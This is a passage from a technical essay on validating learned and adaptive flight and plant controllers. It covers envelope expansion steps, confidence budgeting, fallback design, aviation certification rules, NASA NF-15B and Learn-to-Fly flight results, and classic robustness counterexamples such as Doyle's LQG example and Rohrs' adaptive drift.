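dx/dt = x + 0.2x³ + u

Inside the first envelope, |x| < 0.615, the cubic term is small. If the data cover that envelope evenly, the best linear fit has a ≈ 1.045, within the reported experimental range of 0.95 to 1.05. The linear model therefore certifies |x| < 0.905.

At full input, the true plant can recover only while x + 0.2x³ is below 1, which means |x| < 0.869. A run that starts at x = 0.88 is inside the certified region, yet x drifts outwards and passes 1 after about 1.7 seconds. More data from the first envelope would narrow the range around 1.045 and make the engineers more confident in the wrong limit.

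The residual, the part of the motion that the linear model does not explain, gives some warning. For positive x it is slightly negative in the middle of the range and rises to +0.019 at the edge. If each reading of dx/dt has a random error of 0.1, about 115 readings near the edge are needed before the residual exceeds twice its standard error. Averaging over the whole envelope would dilute it, so the gate should test the residual at the edge separately. At x = 0.905 the residual would be 0.107, nearly six times as large as at the edge. The linear model predicts that x moves back towards zero at a rate of only about 0.05 there, so x would in fact move away from zero.

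### How large a step to take

The step should depend on how fast the plant could change beyond the data. Let r be the edge of the current envelope, and let G be an upper confidence limit on the outward growth rate measured there with the input's effect removed. If this growth rate can rise by at most L per unit of x, and the actuator can push back with strength at least b_min, then the envelope may grow by up to

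(b_min − G) / L

provided the controller uses full input beyond r, as it does here. This is a one-dimensional version of the way Berkenkamp and colleagues extend safety from tested points to their neighbours in the theoretical analysis.

Suppose b_min is 0.95, G is 0.02 above the true growth rate, and engineers know from the physics that L is at most 1.6. The edge then moves from 0.615 to 0.783, 0.815 and 0.819, and approaches 0.820 without reaching it. The steps shrink because the actuator has less push left at each new edge. The final envelope stops short of 0.869 because of the errors in b and G, and better measurements would recover part of the difference.

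If engineers took L = 1.05 from the linear fit, the first step alone would reach 0.871, just past the true limit. L has to come from knowledge of the plant outside the envelope, because engineers cannot determine it from recordings made inside.

Refitting after each step helps catch errors that the first check missed. With data up to 0.783, the linear fit gives a ≈ 1.074, outside the earlier range. The gate should then fail, and adding a cubic term to the model would be a sensible repair.

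Engineers can also reserve some flight conditions for checking an aircraft model. In *Development and Validation of a Flight-Identified Full-Envelope Business Jet Simulation Model*, Berger, Tischler and colleagues identified a Learjet's dynamics at five flight conditions and used two others for validation. They limit the model to normal manoeuvring and exclude stall and spin. Interpolating between tested conditions is much safer than extrapolating beyond them, so the outermost points of an envelope deserve the most data.

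### Spending confidence across the gates

Suppose there are five gates, and each relies on an uncertainty set with 95 percent confidence. Each set has up to a 5 percent chance of excluding the true plant, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 25 percent. This guarantees only 75 percent confidence for the whole sequence. Independent errors would raise that to 77 percent, but successive gates usually share data and equipment, so independence isn't a safe assumption. Raising the confidence at each gate to 99 percent brings the guarantee for the sequence back to 95 percent.

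Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent requires more data. For two parameters, it makes the confidence ellipse 24 percent wider in every direction, and shrinking the ellipse back to its earlier size takes about 54 percent more samples. The proportional increase is about the same for trials without failure, where showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes 459 successes instead of 299.

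If engineers don't know how many stages there will be, they can allow an error probability of 2.5 percent at the first gate and halve it at each later one. The total never exceeds 5 percent. A second attempt at a failed gate counts as another gate, because otherwise a team could repeat the experiment until a recording passed by chance.

The same accounting applies within one stage. If the errors are Gaussian, a limit of two standard deviations, as in the pendulum experiment, is too low at about 2.3 percent of points. The confidence for the whole certified region could therefore be well below that for a single point, although neighbouring points share most of their error, so these are not all separate mistakes.

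None of this covers a wrong model structure, such as the linear model in the cubic example.

### What the fallback has to be able to do

A fallback protects the machine only if it can recover from every state the machine might be in when the fallback takes over. Because detection and switching take time, these include states the machine could reach after the alarm.

In the running example, suppose the monitor raises an alarm at |x| = m and the fallback takes over T seconds later. In the worst case, the learned controller has failed and pushes outwards at full strength in the meantime. Solving the plant's equation shows that recovery is still possible if

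m < (b/a)(2e^(−aT) − 1)

For the first uncertainty set, the worst plant has a = 1.3 and b = 0.8. The alarm must come before |x| reaches 0.465 if switching takes T = 0.1 seconds, or 0.334 if it takes 0.2 seconds. If switching takes longer than about 0.53 seconds, no alarm threshold works. The learned controller's envelope must therefore be smaller than the region |x| < 0.615 where the fallback is safe, and a faster monitor can enlarge it without changing either controller.

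A weaker fallback shrinks the recoverable region further. If the fallback can use only 80 percent of the actuator's range, it recovers for |x| < 0.49 on the worst plant, even with no switching delay. Engineers who enlarge the envelope because the new controller handles more states also have to check that the fallback can handle those states. If the fallback is recurrent, its memory has to be ready before it takes over.

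Berkenkamp and colleagues use the latest verified policy as its own fallback, so the recoverable region can grow with the envelope. This protects well against risky exploratory inputs, but not against faults in the policy's code or computer. It also gives little protection if the plant model is wrong, because exploration and fallback rely on the same certificate. A separate, simpler fallback guards against more kinds of failure but usually limits the envelope.

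Switching back can also cause trouble, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a loop with several states diverge even when each controller stabilises it on its own. The usual remedy is to require a minimum time in each mode or to keep the fallback on until a person resets it.

### The margins that aviation rules require

US rules for large aeroplanes, in Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, set few numerical requirements for a control loop. The clearest is in section 25.629, which covers aeroelastic stability (the interaction of airflow, structure and controls). In normal conditions, the aeroplane must be free of instability throughout its design speed envelope enlarged by 15 percent in equivalent airspeed. Flight tests must also show a proper margin of damping up to the highest demonstrated speed, with no large and rapid loss of damping as the aeroplane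 approaches that speed. The limit on damping loss resembles the edge test for the cubic term, because a steep trend at the boundary is a reason to stop even when the current value is acceptable.

Section 25.672 applies the fallback requirement to stability augmentation and other automatic systems. The aeroplane must remain safely controllable after any single failure, even at the most critical speed or altitude within its approved limits.

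SAE AS94900, the general specification for military flight control systems, sets numerical stability margins that follow those of its predecessor, the military specification MIL-F-9490D. For rigid-body motions above 0.06 hertz in the normal speed range, the loop must tolerate gain changes of 6 dB and phase changes of 45 degrees. For structural vibration modes, it must tolerate 8 dB and 60 degrees. At the limit speed, the rigid-body margins fall to 4.5 dB and 30 degrees, and at 1.15 times that speed the nominal loop need only be stable.

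If engineers required the 6 dB gain margin and 45-degree phase margin for every plant in the running example's uncertainty set, u = −2x would fail both tests before the experiments. After them, it would pass on phase, with 56 degrees, but still fail on gain, with 5.2 dB. The slope needed to pass both tests would change from about −3.2 to about −2.2. Better identification therefore allows a controller with lower gain, which is useful on a machine with delays or flexible parts.

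US guidance on system safety sets a target probability of around one in a billion per flight hour for failures that could destroy the aeroplane. Showing this through trials alone would take about three billion failure-free hours by the 3/n rule. Gates at 95 or 99 percent confidence can't support such a claim without evidence from design, redundancy and analysis.

### Rules for learned functions

These margins apply to the loop however the controller was designed, but certification also examines how engineers developed the software. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that a joint study by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE found existing standards inadequate for safety-critical AI. Conventional certification traces each piece of code to a requirement, which engineers can't do for individual network weights.

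SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a guideline, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), to fill the gap. Its first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning, on examples with known correct outputs, and that stop learning before deployment. A second issue will cover reinforcement learning. The first issue also goes no higher than development assurance level C. Level A is the strictest and covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, though EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026.

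A neural policy with sole authority over a primary flight control would probably need level A, so this draft could not cover it. A separate fallback may change that, because ARP4754, the general guideline for aircraft systems, can allow one item at level A and another at level C when a catastrophe would require independent errors in both. The draft might therefore cover a learned controller with a level A monitor and fallback, if the controller was trained by imitation and then frozen. The fallback would have to recover the aircraft from every state in which the monitor might switch to it.

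In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly separates learned systems, which are fixed before use, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. It favours starting with lower-risk applications. Under either approach, each stage of an envelope expansion would need a frozen controller with its own evidence. Methods that retune the policy after every measurement could be used only in the test programme.

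In November 2025, Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this general framework into the rules for individual areas of aviation. EASA released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper on 3 June 2026.

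In a summary for an aviation conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists the questions that authorities should ask applicants, including where the boundaries of the intended operating domain lie, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how operators will detect data drift or falling performance after deployment. EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system, but the summary gives no numerical thresholds. An applicant with a learned controller would therefore still have to propose and defend the margins, confidence levels and step sizes.

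## Tests on aircraft, robots and other real machines

A real aircraft has every lag, flexible part and sensor fault that a model might leave out. NASA has flown several neural and adaptive controllers since 1999, and its reports describe failures as well as successes. Most of these controllers kept adjusting themselves during flight, which makes them harder to validate than a network with fixed weights.

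What engineers learn about stability also depends on what the learned part commands. If it sets the control surfaces directly, its own feedback has to keep the aircraft stable. If it only sends roll or pitch commands to a conventional inner loop, that loop stabilises the aircraft, so a successful flight is weak evidence that the learned part could do the same.

### A network that learned without controlling

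NASA's longest series of neural network flights used the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 with canards (small extra wings ahead of the main ones) and no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. NASA wanted a controller that could cope with sudden damage or failure. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 when its wing sweep changed without a matching transfer of fuel, which changed its stability more than the control system could handle.

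In the first version, a network trained before flight stored the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients, and a conventional optimal controller used them to calculate its gains. The network influenced the feedback but did not directly command the control surfaces. Williams reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the team had trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft now had round ones. Nobody noticed the mismatch until after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch.

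When the programme resumed in 2001, the team kept the faulty network to see whether a second network could learn the corrections in flight. In the summer of 2003, this second network ran open loop. It calculated corrections from live measurements. The aircraft recorded these corrections and sent them to the ground, but the controller did not use them.

An automatic 15-second manoeuvre moved the control surfaces at different frequencies so that an estimation program could separate their effects. Pilots tend to move several surfaces together, and this correlation caused so much trouble that the team cut the estimated coefficients from 26 to 13. Statistical tests rejected doubtful estimates before the network could learn from them.

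The largest correction was to the coefficient that relates pitching moment to angle of attack. Two repeats of the manoeuvre gave corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024, more than half the stored value. The corrections to a vertical-force coefficient varied more, at 0.0017 and 0.0030, but were small compared with its stored value. When Williams put the corrections into the simulator, its response moved closer to the flight data, and the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best grade.

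This tested the estimator cheaply and safely, but the recordings came from an aircraft flying with the old gains. If the controller had used the corrections, its gains would have changed, and so would the data the network learned from next. Open-loop flights can't show whether the gains and the network would settle when each affects the other.

### Limiting what a faulty network can do

The second version, which flew with the network active in 2006, turned the pilot's stick movements into a desired response. A simplified aerodynamic model calculated the surface deflections needed to produce it, and a conventional feedback controller corrected the remaining error. A small neural network added another correction to the same command. Conventional software still converted the total into surface movements, but the network was part of the inner loop and could stabilise or destabilise it.

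The network ran on a single research computer, while the flight control computers had four redundant channels. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) say the worst likely failure was a hardover, a false command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. The flight control computers therefore checked the network's commands and could switch back to the conventional control laws.

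Before flight, the team ran the same test inputs through the original block diagram, the C code generated from it, and that code on the flight hardware. The results from the flight hardware could not match the others exactly, because the program used 64-bit numbers and the aircraft's data bus carried only 16 bits. Each written requirement also had a scripted test, which a test conductor and a witness marked as passed or failed. Tests like these show that the software implements the design, but the design might still be unstable.

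The first safety monitor disengaged the network whenever the aircraft exceeded fixed limits. The wider of two sets of limits allowed angles of attack from −4 to 12 degrees and normal accelerations from −2 to 5 g. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, too late to stop the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did not disengage the network. The pilots would accept a change of at most 2 g in normal acceleration and 0.5 g sideways.

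Larson and colleagues solved this with a floating limiter, which works as follows:

1. The limiter places a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators allow.
2. The window slowly drifts to centre itself on the command, so the network can still build up the large, steady correction that a damaged aircraft may need.
3. If the command moves quickly in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window and can then move only at the drift rate. The network stops learning.
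4. If the command stays at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the conventional control laws take over.

With the limiter, the simulated pitch hardover reached only about 2.3 g.

The running example shows why a limiter also enlarges the usable envelope. On the worst plant considered earlier (a = 1.3, b = 0.8), with a switching delay of T = 0.2 seconds, the alarm had to come before |x| reached 0.334. If a limiter holds a failed controller's outward push to a fraction c of full strength, the condition becomes

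m < (b/a)((1 + c)e^(−aT) − c)

For c = 0.35, the alarm can wait until |x| reaches 0.425.

A large, legitimate correction may trip a limiter meant to catch faults, so the team kept the limits tight before a simulated failure and loosened them afterwards. For a locked tail surface, the permitted drift in pitch rose from 1 to at least 50 degrees per second squared, each second. Even so, the largest failures sometimes tripped the limiter in simulation within a few computing cycles of engagement. This happened less often with recorded inputs from real pilots than with pre-programmed inputs, because the pilots compensated for the reduced stability.

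The team also used simulation to check the loads on the structure. A program inserted a hardover at every half second of a manoeuvre, which took 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. The team didn't fly any condition in which the load exceeded 80 percent of the design limit, unless further runs showed that the pre-programmed stick inputs had partly caused the excess. In one level-flight case, a hardover without the limiter produced 11 g and more than twice the design limit load on the forward fuselage. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g and the load stayed well below 80 percent of the limit.

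Engineers in the control room watched the network's weights on moving charts. Any limit the aircraft had exceeded stayed red until the pilot reset the system. Engaging the network with a simulated failure took up to 14 switch and button actions, and the control room approved each selection beforehand and confirmed it afterwards.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed another monitor for the same project, which calculates a Bayesian confidence interval for the network's output. The interval widened sharply after a simulated canard failure and narrowed again as the network adapted. An operator could use it to see whether the network had settled. But a network can settle on gains that leave the control loop with little stability margin, so a narrow interval is not evidence of stability.

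### Simulated failures and pilot ratings

The 2006 flights used software to create two kinds of artificial failure. In normal flight, the NF-15B's canards move with the angle of attack and keep the aircraft stable in pitch. The first failure multiplied this response by a number lower than 1, and the lower the number, the less stable the aircraft. The second froze the left stabilator, one of two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll.

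In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues first flew the research controller without the neural network, then with the network but no failure. They next tested canard failures, with multipliers from 0.8 down to −0.5, and finally a locked stabilator. At each step, pilots checked the transients on engaging and disengaging the system, and engineers checked the structural loads. The pilots flew in formation or tracked a turning aircraft at 3 g only after these checks.

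Most measured loads stayed below 70 percent of the design limit, though a few on the ailerons reached 84 percent. The team had hoped to run its loads model on board as a safety monitor, but the flight computer had too little memory. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model wasn't accurate enough for this anyway. Its limits needed repeated adjustment against flight data, and with the model on board, each adjustment would have meant changing and retesting flight software.

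Two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Level 1 covers ratings of 1 to 3, Level 2 covers 4 to 6, and Level 3 covers 7 to 9. The table gives some of the ratings for holding a precise position on the target.

| Pilot and task | Failure | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, formation | Canard multiplier −0.5 | 3 | 2 |
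| B, 3 g tracking, sideways | Canard multiplier −0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| A, 3 g tracking | Stabilator locked 4 degrees from trim | 4 | 5, or 3 after training manoeuvres |
| B, formation | Stabilator locked 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 sideways |
| B, 3 g tracking, pitch | Stabilator locked 2 degrees from trim | 2.5 | 6 |

The programme aimed to improve handling by one full level after a failure, and it succeeded in some cases. With the stabilator locked at its trim position, for example, pilot A's rating for getting onto the target at 3 g improved from 5 to 3. In other cases the network made handling worse. A locked stabilator causes pitch commands to roll the aircraft as well, and pilot B found that aggressive pitch tracking with the network on could set off a sideways oscillation.

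Small differences between ratings mean little here. Pilot A flew the same failure in formation on two flights with the network off, and gave the task of getting into position a 6 on the first flight and a 3 on the second. The team's predictions were also unreliable. They expected the stabilator locked at trim to be the mildest of the three cases and the one locked 4 degrees from trim to be the worst, but pilot A's formation ratings for the 4-degree case were as good or better.

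The ratings also depended on how long the network had been learning. In one formation test, pilot A noticed a tendency to oscillate that faded after about 30 seconds, as the recorded weights changed. A rating from the first 30 seconds therefore applies to a different controller from a later rating, and a pilot whose aircraft is really damaged has to fly with both.

### Stability margins measured in flight

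In later flights with more severe canard failures, the team measured stability margins with and without the network. The pilot moved the stick back and forth at gradually increasing frequency. Bosworth used the recordings to calculate the aircraft's frequency response to its stabilator command, then multiplied it by the frequency response of the controller, whose equations the team knew. The product is the loop transfer function L, which gives the gain and phase margins as in the running example.

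The team couldn't measure L directly with these stick inputs, because the controller also sent pilot commands forward along a path that bypassed the feedback. To check the reconstruction, Bosworth calculated the closed-loop response in the same way and compared it with a direct measurement, and the two matched very well. The method also makes good use of the flight, because the recordings provide a direct measurement of the aircraft, the least certain part of the loop.

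Each pair in the table lists the value with the network off, then the value with it on. The delay is the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which the loop gain is 1.

| Canard multiplier | Gain may fall by | Phase margin | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB, 6.3 dB | 47°, 47° | 0.24 s, 0.21 s |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB, 6.5 dB | 41°, 47° | 0.24 s, 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB, 4.6 dB | 28°, 41° | 0.21 s, 0.22 s |
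| −1.50 | 1.7 dB, 5.0 dB | 17°, 46° | 0.15 s, 0.21 s |
| −1.75 | 0.6 dB, not flown | 12°, not flown | 0.12 s, not flown |

Without the network, a multiplier of −1.75 left the aircraft barely stable: a 7 percent loss of loop gain would have destabilised it. At −1.50, the network raised the tolerable loss of gain from 18 to 44 percent. SAE AS94900 specifies a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees. With the network, the loop met both requirements at −0.50 and −1.00 but fell short on gain at the two more severe settings. Without the network, it fell short on gain at every setting.

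For a mild failure (−1.00), the network improved both the gain and phase margins but reduced the delay that the loop could tolerate by about 15 percent. The higher loop gain caused this reduction, as in the running example when the controller changed from u = −2x to u = −4x.

These margins also describe a controller whose weights were still changing. Bosworth used the average weights over each frequency sweep and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Reconstructions with weights from different moments gave responses on either side of the directly measured response, which suggests that the approximation was reasonable. But a loop can have good margins when the weights are held fixed at each set of values and still be unstable while they change.

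The frequency sweep caused some of the change. At high frequencies the aircraft cannot follow the pilot's stick inputs, so the error stays large and the network keeps adapting. When the pilot repeated the sweep at a multiplier of −1.50 without resetting the network, one weight reached its limit. The loop gain rose further, which reduced the high-frequency gain margin, and a resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second.

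In the running example, suppose an adaptation rule raises the controller's gain whenever |x| is too large. A command that the plant can't follow would keep the error large, so the rule would keep raising the gain. Each increase would shrink the delay margin, but the rule's input wouldn't reflect this until the loop began to oscillate. The NF-15B had the same weakness, because its network responded to tracking error and didn't measure margin. Bosworth suggests adding a margin measurement, or adapting the desired response so that the aircraft can follow it without a high gain.

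Larson and colleagues mention a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and weights stay bounded. The flight results are consistent with the proof, since a weight that drifts to its limit is still bounded. But boundedness is a much weaker guarantee than convergence, and engineers can't use it to predict how much margin will remain.

The flights with the network stopped at −1.50, where the conventional controller could still have kept the aircraft stable if the network had disengaged. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the network only increased the margins of an already stable aircraft. The flights did not test whether it could stabilize one that would otherwise have diverged.

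### Adaptive control on the F/A-18

The follow-on programme flew simpler adaptive controllers on a full-size F/A-18 and finished in January 2011. Its research computers could calculate the control surface commands, so the adaptive part was part of the stabilising loop. The production flight computers took back control if the research system disengaged.

Pavlock, Larson and Less report in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research* that the test team first ran a copy of the production control laws on a research processor and had pilots compare it with the original in flight. To check timing and fault handling without introducing a new control law, the team then sent the same commands through a second research computer, which returned them unchanged. It next tested a new controller with fixed gains, and added adaptation only after pilots had found that controller acceptable.

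The team chose the flight envelope so that a hardover could not exceed the aircraft's load limits and the pilot would have enough altitude to recover. Software disengaged the research system at the envelope's edge, and a floating limiter slowed any sudden change in command. Engineers who use this approach don't have to trust the controller to avoid structural damage inside the envelope, but the flights provide no evidence about conditions outside it.

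Five pilots tested three adaptive controllers over ten flights. The simplest had one adaptive gain each for pitch and roll. The second adjusted those gains with a more elaborate rule that responded to undesirable motion, and the third added another gain in each axis to handle coupling between pitch and roll. All three tracked better than the fixed-gain controller when the team artificially reduced the aircraft's damping. The three were hard to tell apart with reduced pitch damping, but the more complex versions did better with reduced roll damping.

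The most complex controller received consistently better ratings than the other two in the reduced-damping tests, but the aircraft still handled worse and required more work to fly than when healthy. In tests where roll commands also caused pitching, increasing the controller's complexity reduced this coupling, and ratings matched those for the healthy aircraft.

Pilots also found small pitch oscillations while getting into position for a tracking test. The simulations had mostly begun with the test itself, so Pavlock and colleagues recommend simulating the whole flight profile.

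*Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes how NASA later used an F/A-18 to test the adaptive part of the autopilot for its Space Launch System rocket. The aircraft can imitate much of a rocket's motion, so engineers could try the algorithm many times with a pilot on board before a launch, which offers only one attempt.

### Learning to fly from almost nothing

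The NF-15B and F/A-18 controllers were built on detailed knowledge of a healthy aircraft. The controller in NASA's Learn-to-Fly project started with only a rough guess at the aircraft's dynamics, then identified them and designed its own feedback in flight. Snyder, Bacon and colleagues report 13 flights over about two and a half weeks with two kinds of small uncrewed aircraft in *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*. The controller set the control surfaces directly.

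During learning, the system added small test signals to the surface commands and recorded measurements 50 times a second. Five times a second, it chose the statistically useful terms from a fixed list and refitted the aerodynamic model. The controller then calculated its gains from that model. In pitch, for example, it estimated a natural frequency ω and aimed for a damping ratio of 0.8, which gives a gain of 1.6ω on pitch rate and 0.625ω on the error in angle of attack.

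A good controller makes this kind of identification harder because it suppresses the test signals along with other disturbances. In simulation, one aircraft's control surfaces developed a high-frequency buzz when identification and control ran together. Some estimates of surface effectiveness were wrong by 30 to 50 percent. Making the controller less aggressive did not help. The team fixed the problem by changing which terms the model could use, so a poor model structure was at least part of the cause.

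Most of the flights used the E1, a small propeller-driven racing model whose pilot could take over by radio at any time. The system flew the normal aircraft well. The team then destabilised it in pitch by feeding the angle of attack to one elevator, without giving the controller any information about the change. In the harder test, the human pilot could barely control the aircraft even with nearly full stick movements. The automatic system went through a couple of large pitch oscillations while still using a model of a stable aircraft. It then identified the instability, changed its gains and flew to its waypoint.

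A simpler controller with a conventional autopilot structure flew once and produced an unstable roll oscillation. The system estimated the aircraft's dynamics while the pilot flew, then kept the estimates fixed. One handover happened at about half the target speed, where the control surfaces produce only about a quarter of the force they produce at the target speed. The controller had therefore set a roll-rate gain of 0.5, compared with 0.06 in an earlier handover at the target speed. As the automatic throttle accelerated the aircraft, the surfaces became more effective, the loop gain became too high, and the pilot took over.

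In the running example, let b be 0.25 at half speed and 1 at full speed, with a equal to 1 at both. At half speed, the controller u = −8x produces the same feedback as u = −2x does at full speed, so it tolerates a delay of 0.60 seconds. If the aircraft accelerates to full speed and the gain stays the same, the tolerable delay drops to 0.18 seconds. An engineer who measured the margin just before the handover would have found nothing wrong. Snyder and colleagues' remedy is to recalculate the gains from current flight measurements even when identification has stopped.

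The other aircraft was Woodstock, an unpowered glider with an unusual wing layout, which the team released from a tethered balloon. It started with an angle of attack well beyond 90 degrees and almost no airspeed. Both flights failed. On the first, the controller raised the moving tail immediately after release, and the tail hit the balloon's support structure. The impact broke the tail's drive, and the glider spiralled upside down to the ground.

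The second glider cleared the balloon and began to recover. The test range was small, so the guidance system soon commanded a turn, and the glider stalled into a spiral. A faulty altimeter then switched the controller to a landing mode that assumed normal flight. This mode raised the nose to achieve the desired glide path, which kept the aircraft stalled.

Snyder and colleagues conclude that the concept is feasible, although the current system does not work for every aircraft. The E1 started each test in normal flight with a pilot ready to take over, whereas Woodstock started far from any known equilibrium, with little time to learn and apparently no working fallback. Woodstock therefore had no safe initial flight envelope in which the project could collect data and then expand in stages.

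### Controllers frozen before the test

Freezing a controller before flight stops its weights from changing, but it still matters how control is divided between the learned part and the inner loop. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, and NASA's Learn-to-Fly team cites its earlier use for a self-designing controller. From December 2022 to September 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA used it to fly AI agents, including neural policies trained by reinforcement learning. The 21 flights led up to practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board.

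The agents chose the manoeuvres, and the aircraft's conventional flight control system moved the control surfaces. An F-16 relies on that system because it is designed to be unstable in pitch at low speed. The flights therefore provide evidence about the agents' tactics and ability to stay within safety limits, but much less about whether a neural policy could stabilise the aircraft by itself.

Experiments on a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields, give more direct evidence. A vertically stretched plasma drifts into the wall within milliseconds unless feedback corrects it. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural policy, trained in simulation and then frozen, had controlled the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. After a conventional controller had formed the plasma, the policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000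 times a second, with no separate inner loop to stabilise the plasma's position.

These runs lasted only a second or two, but a short run can be strong evidence when an instability grows quickly. If a deviation grows at a rate of 200 per second, for example, one second covers 200 growth times. Covering as many in the running example with a = 1 would take more than three minutes. The successful runs show that the policy stabilised those plasma shapes on that machine, but not how much extra delay or gain it could have tolerated.

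### Margins compared with completed tasks

Of these programmes, only the NF-15B reports stability margins calculated from flight data.

| Programme | What the learned or adaptive part commanded | Main evidence from the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| NF-15B, 2003 | Nothing | Accuracy of the estimated coefficients |
| NF-15B, 2006 and later | A correction inside the inner loop | Pilot ratings, then gain and phase margins |
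| F/A-18 | Control surfaces | Tracking errors and pilot ratings |
| Learn-to-Fly | Control surfaces | Tracking, recovery from instability, and failures |
| X-62A | Manoeuvres | Completed flights and practice dogfights |
| TCV tokamak | Coil voltages | Stable plasma in the planned shapes |

Akella and colleagues also count only completed tasks in their robot trials, so their results don't measure how much the conditions could change before the control loop fails.

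Margins can also miss problems. With a canard multiplier of −0.50, the NF-15B's network improved the gain margin by 1 dB and barely changed the phase margin. But in the earlier flights with the same multiplier, pilot B found that the network made sideways tracking worse. The published margins could not have shown this because they cover only the pitch loop. An aircraft whose failures couple pitch and roll needs a margin that allows both loops to vary together, as the spinning satellite did.

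Engineers could measure more margins without much new equipment. The F/A-18 and Learn-to-Fly aircraft could already add programmed signals to their surface commands, which give cleaner frequency data than a pilot moving the stick. For an adaptive controller, engineers would also have to freeze the weights during each measurement, because otherwise the test signal changes the controller they are measuring, as it did on the NF-15B. They would then have to repeat the measurement after further learning.

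## Counterexamples, accidents and limits on what can be proved

Engineers have to measure stability margins because no design method supplies them automatically, not even one that finds the optimal controller. Validation also relies on assumptions that can fail, as a few well-known counterexamples and a fatal accident show. Some theorems rule out a kind of guarantee altogether, while others show only that it is hard to obtain in the worst case.

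### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs, assuming that sensors measure every state exactly. With one input, the loop stays stable if its gain falls by less than half or rises by any amount, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees. The running example's u = −2x is the limiting case as the weight on deviations approaches zero, and its margins are exactly these guaranteed minimums.

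Real sensors are noisy and seldom measure every state. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller therefore adds an estimator, which reconstructs the state from the measurements and passes its estimate x̂ to the regulator. For the running example, take

dx̂/dt = x̂ + u + 2(x − x̂), u = −2x̂

The gain can now fall only to 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the phase margin drops from 60 degrees to 24.

John Doyle showed in 1978 that a plant with two states can lose nearly all its margin this way. His plant is

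dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

where w is random noise of intensity σ. The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q is the weight on deviations. Solving for the optimal controller gives a regulator gain of f = 2 + √(4 + q) and an estimator gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real input is m times as strong as the model assumes, stability requires

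m < 1 + 1/(fd)

For q = σ = 1, the upper limit is 1.056 and the lower limit is 0.92. For q = σ = 10,000, the upper limit is 1.0001, so an error of one part in ten thousand destabilises the loop. Designers had often raised q and σ because they believed this made a loop less sensitive.

The optimisation treats the model as exact, so its objective does not penalise a fragile controller. The same is true of training a neural policy in a single simulator.

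Doyle's example rules out a margin guaranteed for every LQG controller. Engineers can still guarantee a margin for a particular controller with a short calculation. They can also give up some optimality by designing the estimator as though strong noise entered at the plant's input. In this example, the margins then approach those of the regulator alone. For q = 1, the gain could then fall to 0.47 or rise without limit.

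### Adaptive gains that drift

An adaptive controller can use up its own stability margin, as the NF-15B's network began to do in flight. By 1980, theorists had proved several adaptive control laws stable for wide classes of plants. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that these laws could still fail on a plant as simple as

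2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The adaptive law assumes that the plant consists of only the first factor, which has a time constant of one second. The second factor is a well-damped lag about 15 times faster and hardly affects slow signals.

The controller is u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the reference and y is the measured output. It adjusts both gains to make y follow the output of a reference model. With e for the difference between the two outputs, the rules are

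dk_r/dt = −r e, dk_y/dt = −y e

Suppose r is zero and a constant disturbance of 3 adds to the output. The reference model's output is zero, so e equals y and the second rule becomes dk_y/dt = −y². This means the feedback strength K = −k_y can only rise. At any finite K the output settles near 3/(1 + 2K), which is never zero, so K keeps rising. The first-order model is stable for every positive K, but the full plant becomes unstable when K exceeds 17. Starting from the published value of 0.65, K takes about 800 seconds to reach 17. In the simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, the output also looked settled for a long time before the loop diverged.

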